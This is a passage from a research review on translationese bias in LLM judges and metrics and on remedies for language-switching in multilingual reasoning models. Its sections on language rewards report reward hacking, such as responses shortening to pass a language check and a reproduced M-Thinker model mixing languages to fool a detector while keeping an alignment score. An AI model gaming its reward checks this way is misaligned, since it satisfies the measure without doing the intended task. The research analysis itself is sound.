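For example, if a judge is consistent on 150 pairs and chooses the machine version in 45 of them, the severity is 0.30.

A judge with no preference would have a severity score of about 0.5, and a lower score means that it usually chose the human text. GPT-4o's score was low in high-resource languages and rose as resources fell. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a systematic preference for machine-translated text, but every score in their detailed results is below 0.5. Those results cover judges based on Qwen3, tested on pairs whose machine version also contains a small added error. Before fine-tuning, the judge averaged 0.081 in high-resource languages on Belebele and 0.126 in low-resource ones. The highest score was 0.472, for Yoruba on Aya, a set of open-ended instructions.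 Poor comprehension alone could explain why scores rise as resources fall, since a judge that understood nothing would score about 0.5.

With a severity of 0.3, natural text still wins 70% of the consistent comparisons, so a policy would on average earn more reward by writing naturally. This incentive weakens as the severity approaches 0.5 and reverses only above it. Training could still favor translationese in the kinds of sentence where the judge usually picks the machine version.

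Back-translation is also an imperfect stand-in for translationese. It keeps the content and length roughly constant while adding literal phrasing and plainer vocabulary. But it adds ordinary mistakes too, probably more of them in low-resource languages, and it reflects the habits of a single translation system. A language model that composes directly in Ukrainian may show English influence in other ways. In one of the paper's Chinese examples, the machine version replaces the everyday word for "is" with 乃, a literary word, which makes the sentence sound bookish rather than influenced by English.

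The paper describes its human texts as human-written or high-quality translations, and Belebele has the same passages in every language. So many of the comparisons are between a human translation and a machine's reworking of it.

### Closeness to English and predictability

Zhang and colleagues found two properties that were associated with a win for the machine version. One was closeness to English inside the model. Each of a model's L layers represents a text x as a vector, h_l(x), which can be compared with the average vector for English text at that layer, c_l:

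closeness to English = (1/L) Σ cos(h_l(x), c_l)

The other was how easily the model could predict the text from an English translation of it. For a text of T tokens,

surprisal = −(1/T) Σ log P(x_t | English translation, earlier tokens)

Low surprisal means the text is easy to predict. Given "She washed her hands", *Ella lavó sus manos* would probably have lower surprisal than the more natural *Se lavó las manos*, because it follows the English word for word.

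Machine versions won more often when they were closer to English than the human versions were, and the winners tended to be more predictable. These are only correlations, because the study did not vary either property while holding the rest of the text fixed. An appendix describes the measure of closeness differently and reports a correlation in the opposite direction.

### A judge trained to ignore these properties

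Zhang and colleagues then built DIBJudge, a version of Qwen3 that encodes each text in two separate representations. The judge bases its verdict on one of them, and a compression penalty limits how much information it can hold. The other learns to capture closeness to English and predictability, and serves only during training. A final penalty discourages the two representations from carrying the same information:

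loss = judging error + β · compression + γ · error in capturing the bias + λ · correlation between the representations

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DIBJudge reduced bias severity by an average of 80% on Belebele, 56% on Aya and 75% on XL-Sum, a summarization dataset. The 8-billion-parameter version also judged more accurately, scoring 91.4% on M-RewardBench, compared with 86.1% for the Qwen3 model it started from.

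Zhang and colleagues report the strongest improvements in low-resource languages, but their detailed results for pairs with an added error show the opposite. On Belebele, severity fell from 0.074 to 0.012 in high-resource languages but only from 0.117 to 0.097 in low-resource ones. The team did not use DIBJudge to train a policy, so its effect on a model's writing is unknown.

### Other scorers

A translation metric may favor literal text because it compares the text with its source. *The Art of Asking* (2025) describes rewriting machine-translated prompts in 12 languages to sound more natural. On samples of 100 prompts, the xCOMET score fell in seven languages, by up to 2.95 points in Czech. It rose in the other five, by up to 2.90 points in Basque, where the original translations were the worst. The average barely changed, from 79.53 to 79.43. Using this metric as a reward might therefore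 discourage natural phrasing in Czech while encouraging it in Basque.

Language models can also favor translationese before reinforcement learning starts. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) contains 600 English subtitle sentences, each with a literal machine translation and a native speaker's alternative. For "Poor little thing", the machine translation was *Stackars lilla sak*, which uses a word for objects, where a Swede would say *Din stackare*. The smaller models tested often gave the literal version a higher probability, especially when the prompt included the English sentence.

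### Naturalness after training on a score

In theory, pushing a translation score high enough should make text less natural. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as how well a translation matches its source or a reference translation, and naturalness as how closely a system's output as a whole resembles ordinary text in the target language. They prove that A(N), the best accuracy possible with naturalness of at least N, never increases as N increases. They also prove that, under a further condition, A(N) is concave, so the last gains in accuracy require the largest losses of naturalness.

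For example, the German sentence *Meine Lehrerin ist nett* specifies that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses this information, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. A weak system can still improve in both accuracy and naturalness until it gets close to the theorem's limit.

To estimate this limit, Flamich and colleagues sampled 1,024 German translations of each English test sentence from Gemini 1.5 Flash. They then selected translations by a weighted combination of COMET score and language-model probability. As they gave COMET more weight, the selected German became less probable. This is a form of best-of-n selection, so it shows which outputs COMET favors but not how training would change a policy.

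They also examined systems from WMT24, a translation competition. They describe one system, from the company Unbabel, as clearly optimized for COMET. It led on the automatic metrics, but human raters preferred other systems. It was strong on accuracy but weaker on fluency. Other differences between the systems could explain this result, because the comparison didn't include a version of the Unbabel system from before that optimization.

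*SAGA* (2026) describes preference training that used scores from a program that analyzes grammar. In a 1.3-billion-parameter Swedish model, the rate of successful analysis rose from 87.0% to 97.5%. A second model, which had first trained on Danish, reached 97.0%, but its perplexity on Swedish Wikipedia was 29.7, compared with 41.7 for the first. Models can therefore score about equally well on such a reward but differ in fluency. However, the comparison does not include the starting model's perplexity, and higher perplexity could reflect many problems besides English influence.

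*Omnilingual MT* (2026) compares a translation model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning with a reward that weights chrF++ and MetricX equally. The comparison covers the right stages but uses xCOMET, which doesn't separate naturalness from agreement with the source.

The most direct measurement of naturalness, from the Norwegian experiment by Samuel and colleagues, favors reinforcement learning. They trained two models from the same checkpoint with the same prompts, one to imitate machine-translated answers and the other by reinforcement learning on its own answers. Five native speakers compared the two models' responses to 100 prompts. The model trained by reinforcement learning won 67.5% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. The researchers traced most of the difference to occasional translationese in the other model's answers.

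The judge in this experiment also saw an English reference answer for each prompt, so any preference it had for text predictable from English could have affected the reward. But Samuel and colleagues did not measure whether any of their judges preferred translationese, so the policy may have withstood a biased judge, or its judge may not have been biased.

Nobody appears to have trained a policy against a judge known to favor translationese and measured how natural the policy's text became, so the claim that such judges make models write translationese is untested.

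### What preference data can change

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) measured English influence in text that was not a translation in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* They asked six models to describe 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, Chinese and French, and compared the vocabulary and sentence structure with those of human writing. The table shows how often three grammatical patterns appeared per 40,000 equal-length sequences of words.

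| Pattern | Human English | Human Chinese | Chinese by Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb ("he was named") | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Adjective, conjunction, adjective ("blue and white") | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition ("at the end of") | 300 | 3 | 22 |

The models had already gone through several kinds of training, so these figures don't show which stage caused the accent.

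Guo and colleagues then used preference tuning to reduce translationese. The preferred responses were original Chinese answers, and the rejected ones were the same answers translated into English and back. The next table shows each model's divergence from human writing before and after tuning on rejected responses it produced itself. Lower is better.

| Model | Task | Vocabulary | Sentence structure |
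|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Essays | 34.89 → 35.06 | 12.63 → 12.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions | 28.05 → 28.01 | 12.19 → 9.44 |
| Qwen2-7B | Essays | 41.45 → 40.60 | 22.66 → 22.41 |
| Qwen2-7B | Questions | 28.09 → 26.92 | 12.25 → 11.19 |

The clearest improvement was in the sentence structure of answers to questions, and scores on a Chinese knowledge test rose slightly. This shows that preferences can change how much a model's text resembles a translation. Opposite preferences might increase the resemblance, but the experiment did not test this.

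*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) also uses translated text mostly as the bad example. Its preference data pairs answers translated from English with answers written directly in the target language, and 91% of the translated answers ranked worse. This seems to conflict with a general preference for translationese, but the translated answers may have been worse in other ways because they came from a model proficient mainly in English.

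*CAPO* (2025) reports gains of 16–33% in reward accuracy from preference tuning on machine translations that people had corrected. Reward accuracy measures how well the tuned model separates preferred responses from rejected ones, so these gains don't show whether it writes more naturally.

### Is translated training data the cause?

Training on translated data can produce translationese even without a reward. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had expert translators mark unnaturally literal passages in translations by several language models. On average, 45.0% of the English–Chinese documents and 51.1% of the German–English ones were unnaturally literal in more than a fifth of their text. The translators found the same problem in a commonly used training set, where 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones passed the same threshold.

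The models could often write more naturally than this. When GPT-4 polished its own translations, the share of documents over the threshold fell from 43% to 25%. Li and colleagues also used language models to polish the training examples. After fine-tuning on the polished versions, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B translated more naturally, according to both people and automatic measures. This is good evidence that literal examples cause some translationese, because only the training data changed.

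Samuel and colleagues found that the effect of translated data can persist through reinforcement learning. When they translated the policy's initial English examples into Norwegian, its final fluency score was 91.0% instead of 94.2%. Models that only imitated translated answers scored between 68.2% and 85.7%, depending on the translation system.

Supervised training doesn't have to make a model's language worse. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language models only on translated sentence pairs damaged some of their strengths as translators, but adding text in a single language preserved those strengths. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuning eliminated language switches in Greek. Two of the original models had made 16.4 and 9.7 switches per 100 sentences.

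### Telling the causes apart

Comparing a finished model with its pretrained version can't separate the effects of translated data and the reward, because most models go through supervised training before reinforcement learning. Researchers would need to save a checkpoint between these stages. If T is a measure of translationese, then

change from supervised training = T(after supervised training) − T(pretrained model)

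change from reinforcement learning = T(after reinforcement learning) − T(after supervised training)

Reinforcement learning also changes the length and content of responses, which could affect T even if the judge has no preference for translationese. To isolate that preference, researchers could train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with a judge known to prefer translationese and one with a debiased judge:

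effect of the judge's preference = T(biased judge) − T(debiased judge)

They could repeat this with one checkpoint that had learned from native writing and another that had learned from translations. Suppose 5% of the first model's sentences and 30% of the second's contain translationese, and training with the debiased judge changes neither figure. If training with the biased judge raises the second model's figure to 50% but leaves the first's at 5%, the reward is amplifying a pattern the model learned from its data. If it raises the first model's figure to 25%, the reward can spread translationese even in a model that rarely writes it. If it changes neither figure, the data are the better explanation.

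The measure of translationese must be independent of the reward. *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (2024), for example, includes in its reward classifiers that distinguish original text from human and machine translations, so a model could learn to exploit their mistakes. Native speakers, the measures of vocabulary and structure used by Guo and colleagues, or a graded score such as the *Translationese-index* (2025) could provide a separate check.

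Researchers could run a test that needs less compute before any training, by sampling several answers to each prompt and checking whether the ones that read more like translations earn more reward, after accounting for correctness and length. If they don't, the reward does not directly push GRPO toward such answers, at least at the start of training.

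## Which remedies work, what do they cost, and can they be gamed?

If a model switches languages because the reward doesn't depend on language, the obvious remedy is to reward it for using the right one. Several developers of reasoning models have done this, usually with some loss of accuracy, and in some runs the model learned to get the extra reward without really writing in that language. Other remedies change the prompt, the fine-tuning or the model's internal states instead of the reward.

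### Language-consistency rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* uses the share of target-language words in the trace:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words)

The developers added this reward directly to the others, for both reasoning problems and general tasks. To test its effect, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The language consistency of the traces declined steadily without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly lower.

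The French company Mistral used a smaller bonus for its reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (2025). *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* reproduces the method with a bonus of 0.1 for a response in the target language. Mistral's larger model scored 4.3 to 9.9% lower on the 2024 AIME in six other languages than in English, a difference of one to three questions. The base model had a similar gap, so restricting the language of the reasoning may have lowered its scores very little, although Mistral suggests that the restriction may be the reason for the gap. In addition to training, Mistral provides a standard prompt in the model card *Magistral Small 2506* that tells the smaller model to write its thoughts and summary in the user's language.

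These losses are smaller than the 7 to 9 points that Park and colleagues' model lost when they rewarded Ukrainian, perhaps because it had gained so much by switching to English. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) tries to protect accuracy by pairing an all-or-nothing language reward with one that compares each reasoning step with a known correct solution.

### How large must the bonus be?

Return to the policy that solves a third of its problems in Ukrainian and all of them in English, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. As before, a bonus b for every Ukrainian response must exceed the accuracy gap of 2/3. If only correct Ukrainian responses get the bonus, the condition is

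(1/3)(1 + b) > 1, so b > 2

More generally, if accuracy is p_t in the target language and p_d in the dominant one, the first kind of bonus must exceed p_d − p_t and the second p_d/p_t − 1.

If every Ukrainian response receives a bonus b, a wrong Ukrainian answer earns a higher reward than a correct English one once b exceeds 1. Giving the bonus only to correct Ukrainian responses avoids this problem, but the bonus must then be very large where the policy is weak in Ukrainian. For a policy with 5% accuracy in Ukrainian and 60% in English, it would have to exceed 11 before Ukrainian responses earned more on average.

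This calculation is only an illustration because it treats accuracy as fixed. If training raises accuracy in Ukrainian to two-thirds, the required bonuses fall to 1/3 and 1/2. The calculation also averages over easy and hard problems. Suppose the policy solves an easy problem in all eight of its responses, four in each language, and the bonus is only 0.1. The rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so GRPO gives the Ukrainian responses an advantage of +1 and the English ones −1. The small bonus therefore affects the advantages on this problem as much as correctness does on a harder one.

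A small bonus can therefore work, but it doesn't always. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models on mathematics in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. In one comparison, a correct answer earned 0.9 and a response in the right language earned 0.1. By the formula above, that language bonus would offset an accuracy gap of up to 11 points. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave no language-consistent responses in any of the five languages. The 7-billion-parameter model was consistent in 90 to 99.5% of responses in four of them and in none in Korean.

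The Korean result may have occurred because there was almost nothing to reinforce, as under 1% of that model's responses to Korean problems were consistently in Korean after the initial fine-tuning on examples. This can't explain the smaller model's results in French and Portuguese, where about half of the responses were consistent after the same fine-tuning. The bonus was probably too small in those cases.

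The same bonus worked much better in the experiments on progressive code-switching, which used two Qwen3 models and the same five languages. After learning from examples to reason in the target language, the models wrote 83% and 89% of their reasoning steps in it. Further training for correctness alone reduced those shares to 1% and 7%, whereas training for correctness plus the 0.1 bonus raised them to 93% and 98%.

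### Earning the bonus without writing the language

The bonus depends on a program that identifies the language of a response, and a policy may satisfy that program in ways the designers did not intend, such as by writing less. *TLPO* reports that responses kept getting shorter under GRPO with a reward of +1 for a response free of wrong-language text and −1 otherwise. The paper treats this as instability and leaves the run out of its comparisons. But shorter responses are also more likely to earn the +1. If each word has a 0.1% chance of being in the wrong language, a 500-word response is clean 61% of the time and a 50-word response 95% of the time.

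A more elaborate failure involved M-Thinker, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose as an improvement on small bonuses. It has two main parts:

- **A strict language check.** An automatic detector must find exactly one language, the user's, in both the trace and the answer. Any other response gets −1, however good it is.
- **An alignment score.** For each problem, the training keeps a correct English trace written by the model itself. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, compares the intermediate results in the new trace with those in the English one and gives a score from 0 to 1.

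A response that passes the language and format checks earns

R = correct × (1 + alignment)

A correct Thai response with an alignment of 0.8 therefore receives 1.8, a wrong Thai response receives 0 and a correct English response receives −1. The model can't increase its reward by switching to English, however much more accurate it is in English. The alignment score is meant to improve reasoning in the target language by using the model's own English reasoning as a teacher.

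The next table gives the team's results on MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems in ten languages. The results are averages over the five training languages. A response is consistent if it passes the language check.

| Training | Consistent, 1.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B | Consistent, 7B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.0% | 34.8% | 8.3% | 58.6% |
| Correctness only | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% |
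| Correctness and small bonus | 0.0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| M-Thinker, one round | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| M-Thinker, two rounds | 99.5% | 42.7% | 99.4% | 61.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that M-Thinker almost overcomes the trade-off between language and accuracy, since the trained models do better in the user's language than the original models did in any language. But after one round of training, the smaller model was 14 points less accurate than its counterpart trained only for correctness, and the larger model was 9 points less accurate. A second round halved these gaps, but the correctness-only models were trained for only one round.

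The alignment score raised the share of responses that were both correct and consistent by about four points, but this benefit disappeared with a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Language consistency also did not carry over to every untrained language. After two rounds, the smaller model was consistent in over 98% of responses to Spanish and Vietnamese problems, but in only 11% of responses to Arabic ones.

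The progressive code-switching paper reproduced M-Thinker on its own Qwen3 models and found that the two parts worked badly together. One example was a Thai problem about the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 is a terminating decimal. The model answered correctly, but its trace kept switching between Thai, Chinese and English, often within a line. The detector still classified the response as Thai with probability above 0.999999.

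The alignment judge rewards intermediate results that match the English ones, whatever language they are in. The policy could get both rewards by reasoning in its stronger languages and adding enough Thai to pass the detector's check. The small bonus used the same kind of detector and did not lead to this behavior, which suggests that the alignment score created the incentive to mix languages. This is reward hacking under both the strict and the broad definitions, because the detector gave mixed text the score intended for Thai.

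This account comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and its reproduction used different base models and initial fine-tuning. It therefore doesn't establish that the original M-Thinker models mix languages in this way. But the table's near-perfect consistency scores come from the same language-detection library that supplied the reward, so they couldn't reveal such mixing if it occurred.

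### Progressive code-switching

The alternative treats mixed-language reasoning as a stage to pass through. Training starts with traces that are mostly English and gradually requires more of the target language:

1. Take English traces, translate a random 30% of the lines into the target language, and fine-tune the model on these together with ordinary English examples.
2. Train with GRPO, initially asking for only 10% of the steps to be in the target language.
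3. Every 40 updates, check the correct and well-formed responses. If at least 90% of them meet the current threshold, raise it by 10 points, up to a maximum of 95%.

The measure is step-level language consistency:

SLC = (steps in the target language) / (steps containing any natural language)

Each line counts as a step. If a 20-line trace has 12 lines in Korean, 3 in English and 5 with only mathematics, its SLC is 12/15, or 80%, because the mathematics lines are excluded. Scoring each line prevents a few Korean phrases from making the whole trace count as Korean, as they could if the trace got a single label.

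A correct response earns 1, or 1.1 if it meets the threshold. A wrong one earns 0.1, and a badly formatted or repetitive one earns nothing. By the earlier calculation, the 0.1 bonus for meeting the threshold can't outweigh a large accuracy gap. The low initial threshold helps because the policy can earn the bonus while doing most of its reasoning in English.

The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results on MMATH, averaged over the five languages. The last column counts responses that are correct and have at least 90% of their steps in the target language.

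| Training | Accuracy | Steps in target language | Correct and in target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 25.0% | 88.9% | 16.6% |
| Correctness only | 40.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| Correctness and 0.1 bonus | 31.8% | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| M-Thinker, reproduced | 38.8% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Progressive code-switching | 38.3% | 97.6% | 37.1% |

The plain bonus lowered accuracy by 8 points, and progressive code-switching lowered it by less than 2. With the 4-billion-parameter model, progressive code-switching did not reduce accuracy, and 32.3% of its responses were correct and in the target language, compared with 23.4% for M-Thinker and 20.2% for the plain bonus. Its advantage over the plain bonus was smaller on an easier test, where the larger model scored 77.1% with progressive code-switching and 74.2% with the plain bonus.

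M-Thinker's ranking depends on how strict the threshold is. With a threshold of 80% of steps instead of 90%, it scores slightly higher than progressive code-switching, 38.2% to 37.9%. With a threshold of 95%, it falls to 22.9%, while progressive code-switching scores 34.3%.

The methods also started from different fine-tuning data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. A separate test isolates the effect of the rising threshold more closely by replacing it with a bonus proportional to SLC from the start, up to the same 0.1. The policy switched to the target language faster, but its accuracy was lower than with the threshold throughout training and only slightly better than with the plain bonus.

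A policy could cheat a line-by-line measure by packing its English into one very long line. The longest lines were somewhat longer than under the plain bonus in four of the five languages, for example 223 tokens against 184 in French. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to check these lines for mixed languages, and it flagged only 0.7 to 1.6% of them. DeepSeek-V3 played no part in the language reward, which makes this useful evidence, but the check covered only the longest line of each response.

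Neither the reward nor this check would detect translationese, which is a plausible risk here because the model's first examples of target-language reasoning are machine translations of single English lines.

### KL penalties, instructions and forced openings

A KL penalty has to be strong to prevent a switch. In the earlier example where the share of English grew from 10% to 86%, limiting it to 20% would require a β of about 0.25, six times the value in *DeepSeekMath* and 250 times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. That penalty would also restrict everything else the policy might learn.

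If the reference model prefers English, a KL penalty works against the remedy. In progressive code-switching, the penalty slowed the move to the target language early in training. The researchers therefore replaced the reference model with the current policy whenever the divergence passed 0.2, and then applied a weak penalty of 0.001. Removing both steps substantially lowered performance, so the penalty helped stabilize training once the reference model had moved with the policy.

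The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to reason in the user's language. With the released 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised the share of reasoning steps in that language only from 20% to 23% on the easier test. Forcing the trace to open with the word for "Okay" in the user's language raised the share to 93%, but average accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, and accuracy in Korean fell from 64% to 10%. Accuracy barely changed on the harder MMATH problems, where the model already did poorly.

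Zhang and colleagues saw a milder form of the same trade-off in the 7-billion-parameter model they started from. An instruction raised consistency from 8% to 20% but lowered accuracy from 59% to 54%. Making the model restate the question in the user's language before reasoning raised consistency to 25% and left accuracy at 55%. Neither method changes the model, so both can be combined with training, as Mistral does.

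### Fine-tuning against wrong-language text

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model good text but not what to avoid. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* tracked two models through pretraining and found that they became steadily better at predicting both pure Korean and mixed Korean-English text, so nothing had taught them to avoid mixing.

The paper's remedy is ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which trains a model to imitate a preferred response and adds a penalty that grows as a rejected response becomes more likely relative to the preferred one. Each training example paired a Korean prompt with a preferred Korean answer and a rejected English version of it. With ordinary random sampling, the share of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2's responses that were almost entirely in Korean rose from 46.0% to 99.8%. When sampling was so random that the original model almost never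 stayed in Korean, the trained model still did so 96.8% of the time. But training the model only to imitate the Korean answers worked nearly as well, so the penalty may have added little.

The evidence conflicts on whether ORPO reduces accuracy. The same paper found no significant loss on Korean multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, history and vocabulary. In *TLPO*, which tested four models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, ORPO lowered average accuracy by about three points. These tests included mathematics and harder reasoning, which the first paper left out. The score on school arithmetic problems in English fell from 78.5% to 73.1%.

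*TLPO* stands for token-level policy optimization. It tries to avoid such losses by changing only the point where the error happens. The method finds the first token in the wrong language and considers the 16 tokens that the model thought most likely there. It continues each for three more tokens and checks whether the result contains wrong-language text. If p_i is the probability of candidate i and R_i its reward, the advantage is

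A_i = p_i (R_i − μ) / Z

where μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1.

For example, suppose there are three candidate tokens. Two are in the right language, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a reward of 1 each, and one is in the wrong language, with a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0. Then μ is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.375, +0.125 and −0.5. The advantages of the two right-language tokens have the same three-to-one ratio as their probabilities, so the model's preferences among acceptable words should change little.

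The next table compares the methods when English words count as harmless and when they count as errors. A response is clean if it contains no wrong-language words.

| Method | Clean, English allowed | Accuracy | Clean, English an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Imitation | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
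| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

When English was allowed, TLPO removed about three-quarters of the errors with almost no loss of accuracy. When English counted as an error, it removed fewer, and accuracy fell by two points. The team attributes this drop to suppressing a language that the models rely on for knowledge and reasoning. This stricter test also counts legitimate abbreviations and technical terms as errors. TLPO suits stray words better than complete switches to another language, because it needs an identifiable place where the text goes wrong.

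### Acting on the model's internal states

In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that a model is about to switch languages. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many features, some of which respond almost only to one language. The Chinese features became unusually strong just before a model slipped into Chinese. Subtracting the main Chinese feature reduced the number of slips, while subtracting an English feature made little difference.

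Their method teaches the model to keep these features quiet. During ordinary fine-tuning, it adds a penalty whenever a feature for, say, Chinese rises above its usual level in text that is not Chinese:

loss = imitation loss + λ · Σ max(0, f_s(x) − α)

Here f_s(x) is the strength of feature s in the internal state x, α is its average strength in the language of the text, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

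Compared with plain fine-tuning, this method cut unwanted switches to Chinese, Russian or Korean by more than half in 23 of 30 comparisons. Such switches were already rare. In one Qwen3 model, for example, the share of responses containing stray Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%. Most benchmark scores rose or fell by no more than a point or two, though one fell by 2.9 points. The method also needs sparse autoencoders for each model, and the team had to train its own for Qwen3.

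For comparison, Deng and colleagues used GRPO with DeepSeek's share-of-words reward. Its effect ranged from a 65% reduction in stray text to a 157% increase for Korean in a Llama model, where the rate rose from 0.37% to 0.95% of responses. One foreign word in a long response barely changes a reward based on the share of words, so this reward may be poorly suited to such rare errors.

Steering changes the internal state while the model is writing and needs no training of the model. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, ran translations of the same sentences through a model and found the direction v along which its internal states differed most. Since the content was the same, this direction mostly reflected language. At each new token, they changed the state h in the last two layers to

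h′ = h + s · [(h − h̄) · v] v

where h̄ is the average state. A setting of s = −1 removes the language component. Their best settings were mostly between −2 and −5, which reverse it and push the state towards the other language.

Goncharov and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model texts that began in English and switched halfway to another language, then steered the model back to English. An index of code-switching in the continuation fell from 0.64 to 0.03 for Chinese and from 0.62 to 0.11 for Spanish. But small changes in the steering parameter s could turn fluent text into endless repetition, and the settings that lowered the index most were also the most likely to cause this. They did not measure whether the text kept its meaning. They also steered only towards English, whereas correcting the drift in most of the training experiments would require steering away from English.

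None of these methods changes the reward, so later reinforcement learning could undo them. The Qwen3 models had also learned to use the target language through fine-tuning, but abandoned it when trained for correctness alone. Applying a method after reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but the method then has to remove a habit that training has already strengthened.

### Which remedy for which cause?

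A language reward can outweigh a scoring gap, but it doesn't fix the faulty scorer. Better remedies change the scorer itself, for example by making a verifier recognize equivalent answer formats, training a judge to ignore closeness to English, or adding word alignment to a translation reward.

Another option is to compare responses only with others in the same language. *CroCo* samples 64 responses to each prompt in each language and scores them with a reward model trained on English preferences. It then trains the policy to prefer the best response to one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. If the reward model gives every Danish response the same extra points, the comparison cancels them. The tuned 9-billion-parameter model beat its original version in all seven languages tested, with win rates of 53.8 to 58.4% under one judge and 51.1 to 56.9% under another. The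 method still needs a reward model that can tell good Danish responses from bad ones.

In GRPO, one could similarly subtract from each response's reward the average for responses in the same language within the group. English and Ukrainian responses would then both have an average advantage of zero, so a gap in scoring or capability between the languages would not favor switching. Training would not favor a return to Ukrainian either, so if the original reward omitted the requirement to answer in Ukrainian, that requirement would still need its own reward.

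| Remedy | Capability gap | Scoring gap | Omitted requirement | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-consistency reward | Outweighs it if large enough | Outweighs it if large enough | Adds it to the reward | Often lowers accuracy; detectors make mistakes |
| M-Thinker | Narrows it through the alignment score | No direct effect | Adds it as a strict check | Needs a strong judge; the two rewards can encourage mixing |
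| Progressive code-switching | Narrows it in stages | No direct effect | Adds it in stages | Needs translated traces; may miss translationese |
| KL penalty | Slows the switch | Slows the switch | Does not add it | Slows other learning; protects English if the model starts there |
| Instruction or forced opening | No effect | No effect | States or imposes it during use | Instructions are weak; forced openings can greatly reduce accuracy |
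| ORPO, TLPO or SASFT | Little direct effect | No effect | Teaches it outside the reward | Later reinforcement learning may undo it |
| Steering | No effect | No effect | Imposes it during use | Sensitive settings; risk of repetition |
| Better answer matching, debiased judges, word alignment or same-language comparisons | Only same-language comparisons remove its pull | Reduces it | Does not add it | Most require finding the scorer's fault first |
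| English prompts mixed into target-language training | No effect | No effect | Separates following the user from always using one language | Needs suitable prompts in both languages |
| Distillation from an earlier version | No direct effect | Avoids the faulty scorer | Restores the earlier habit | Needs a good earlier version |
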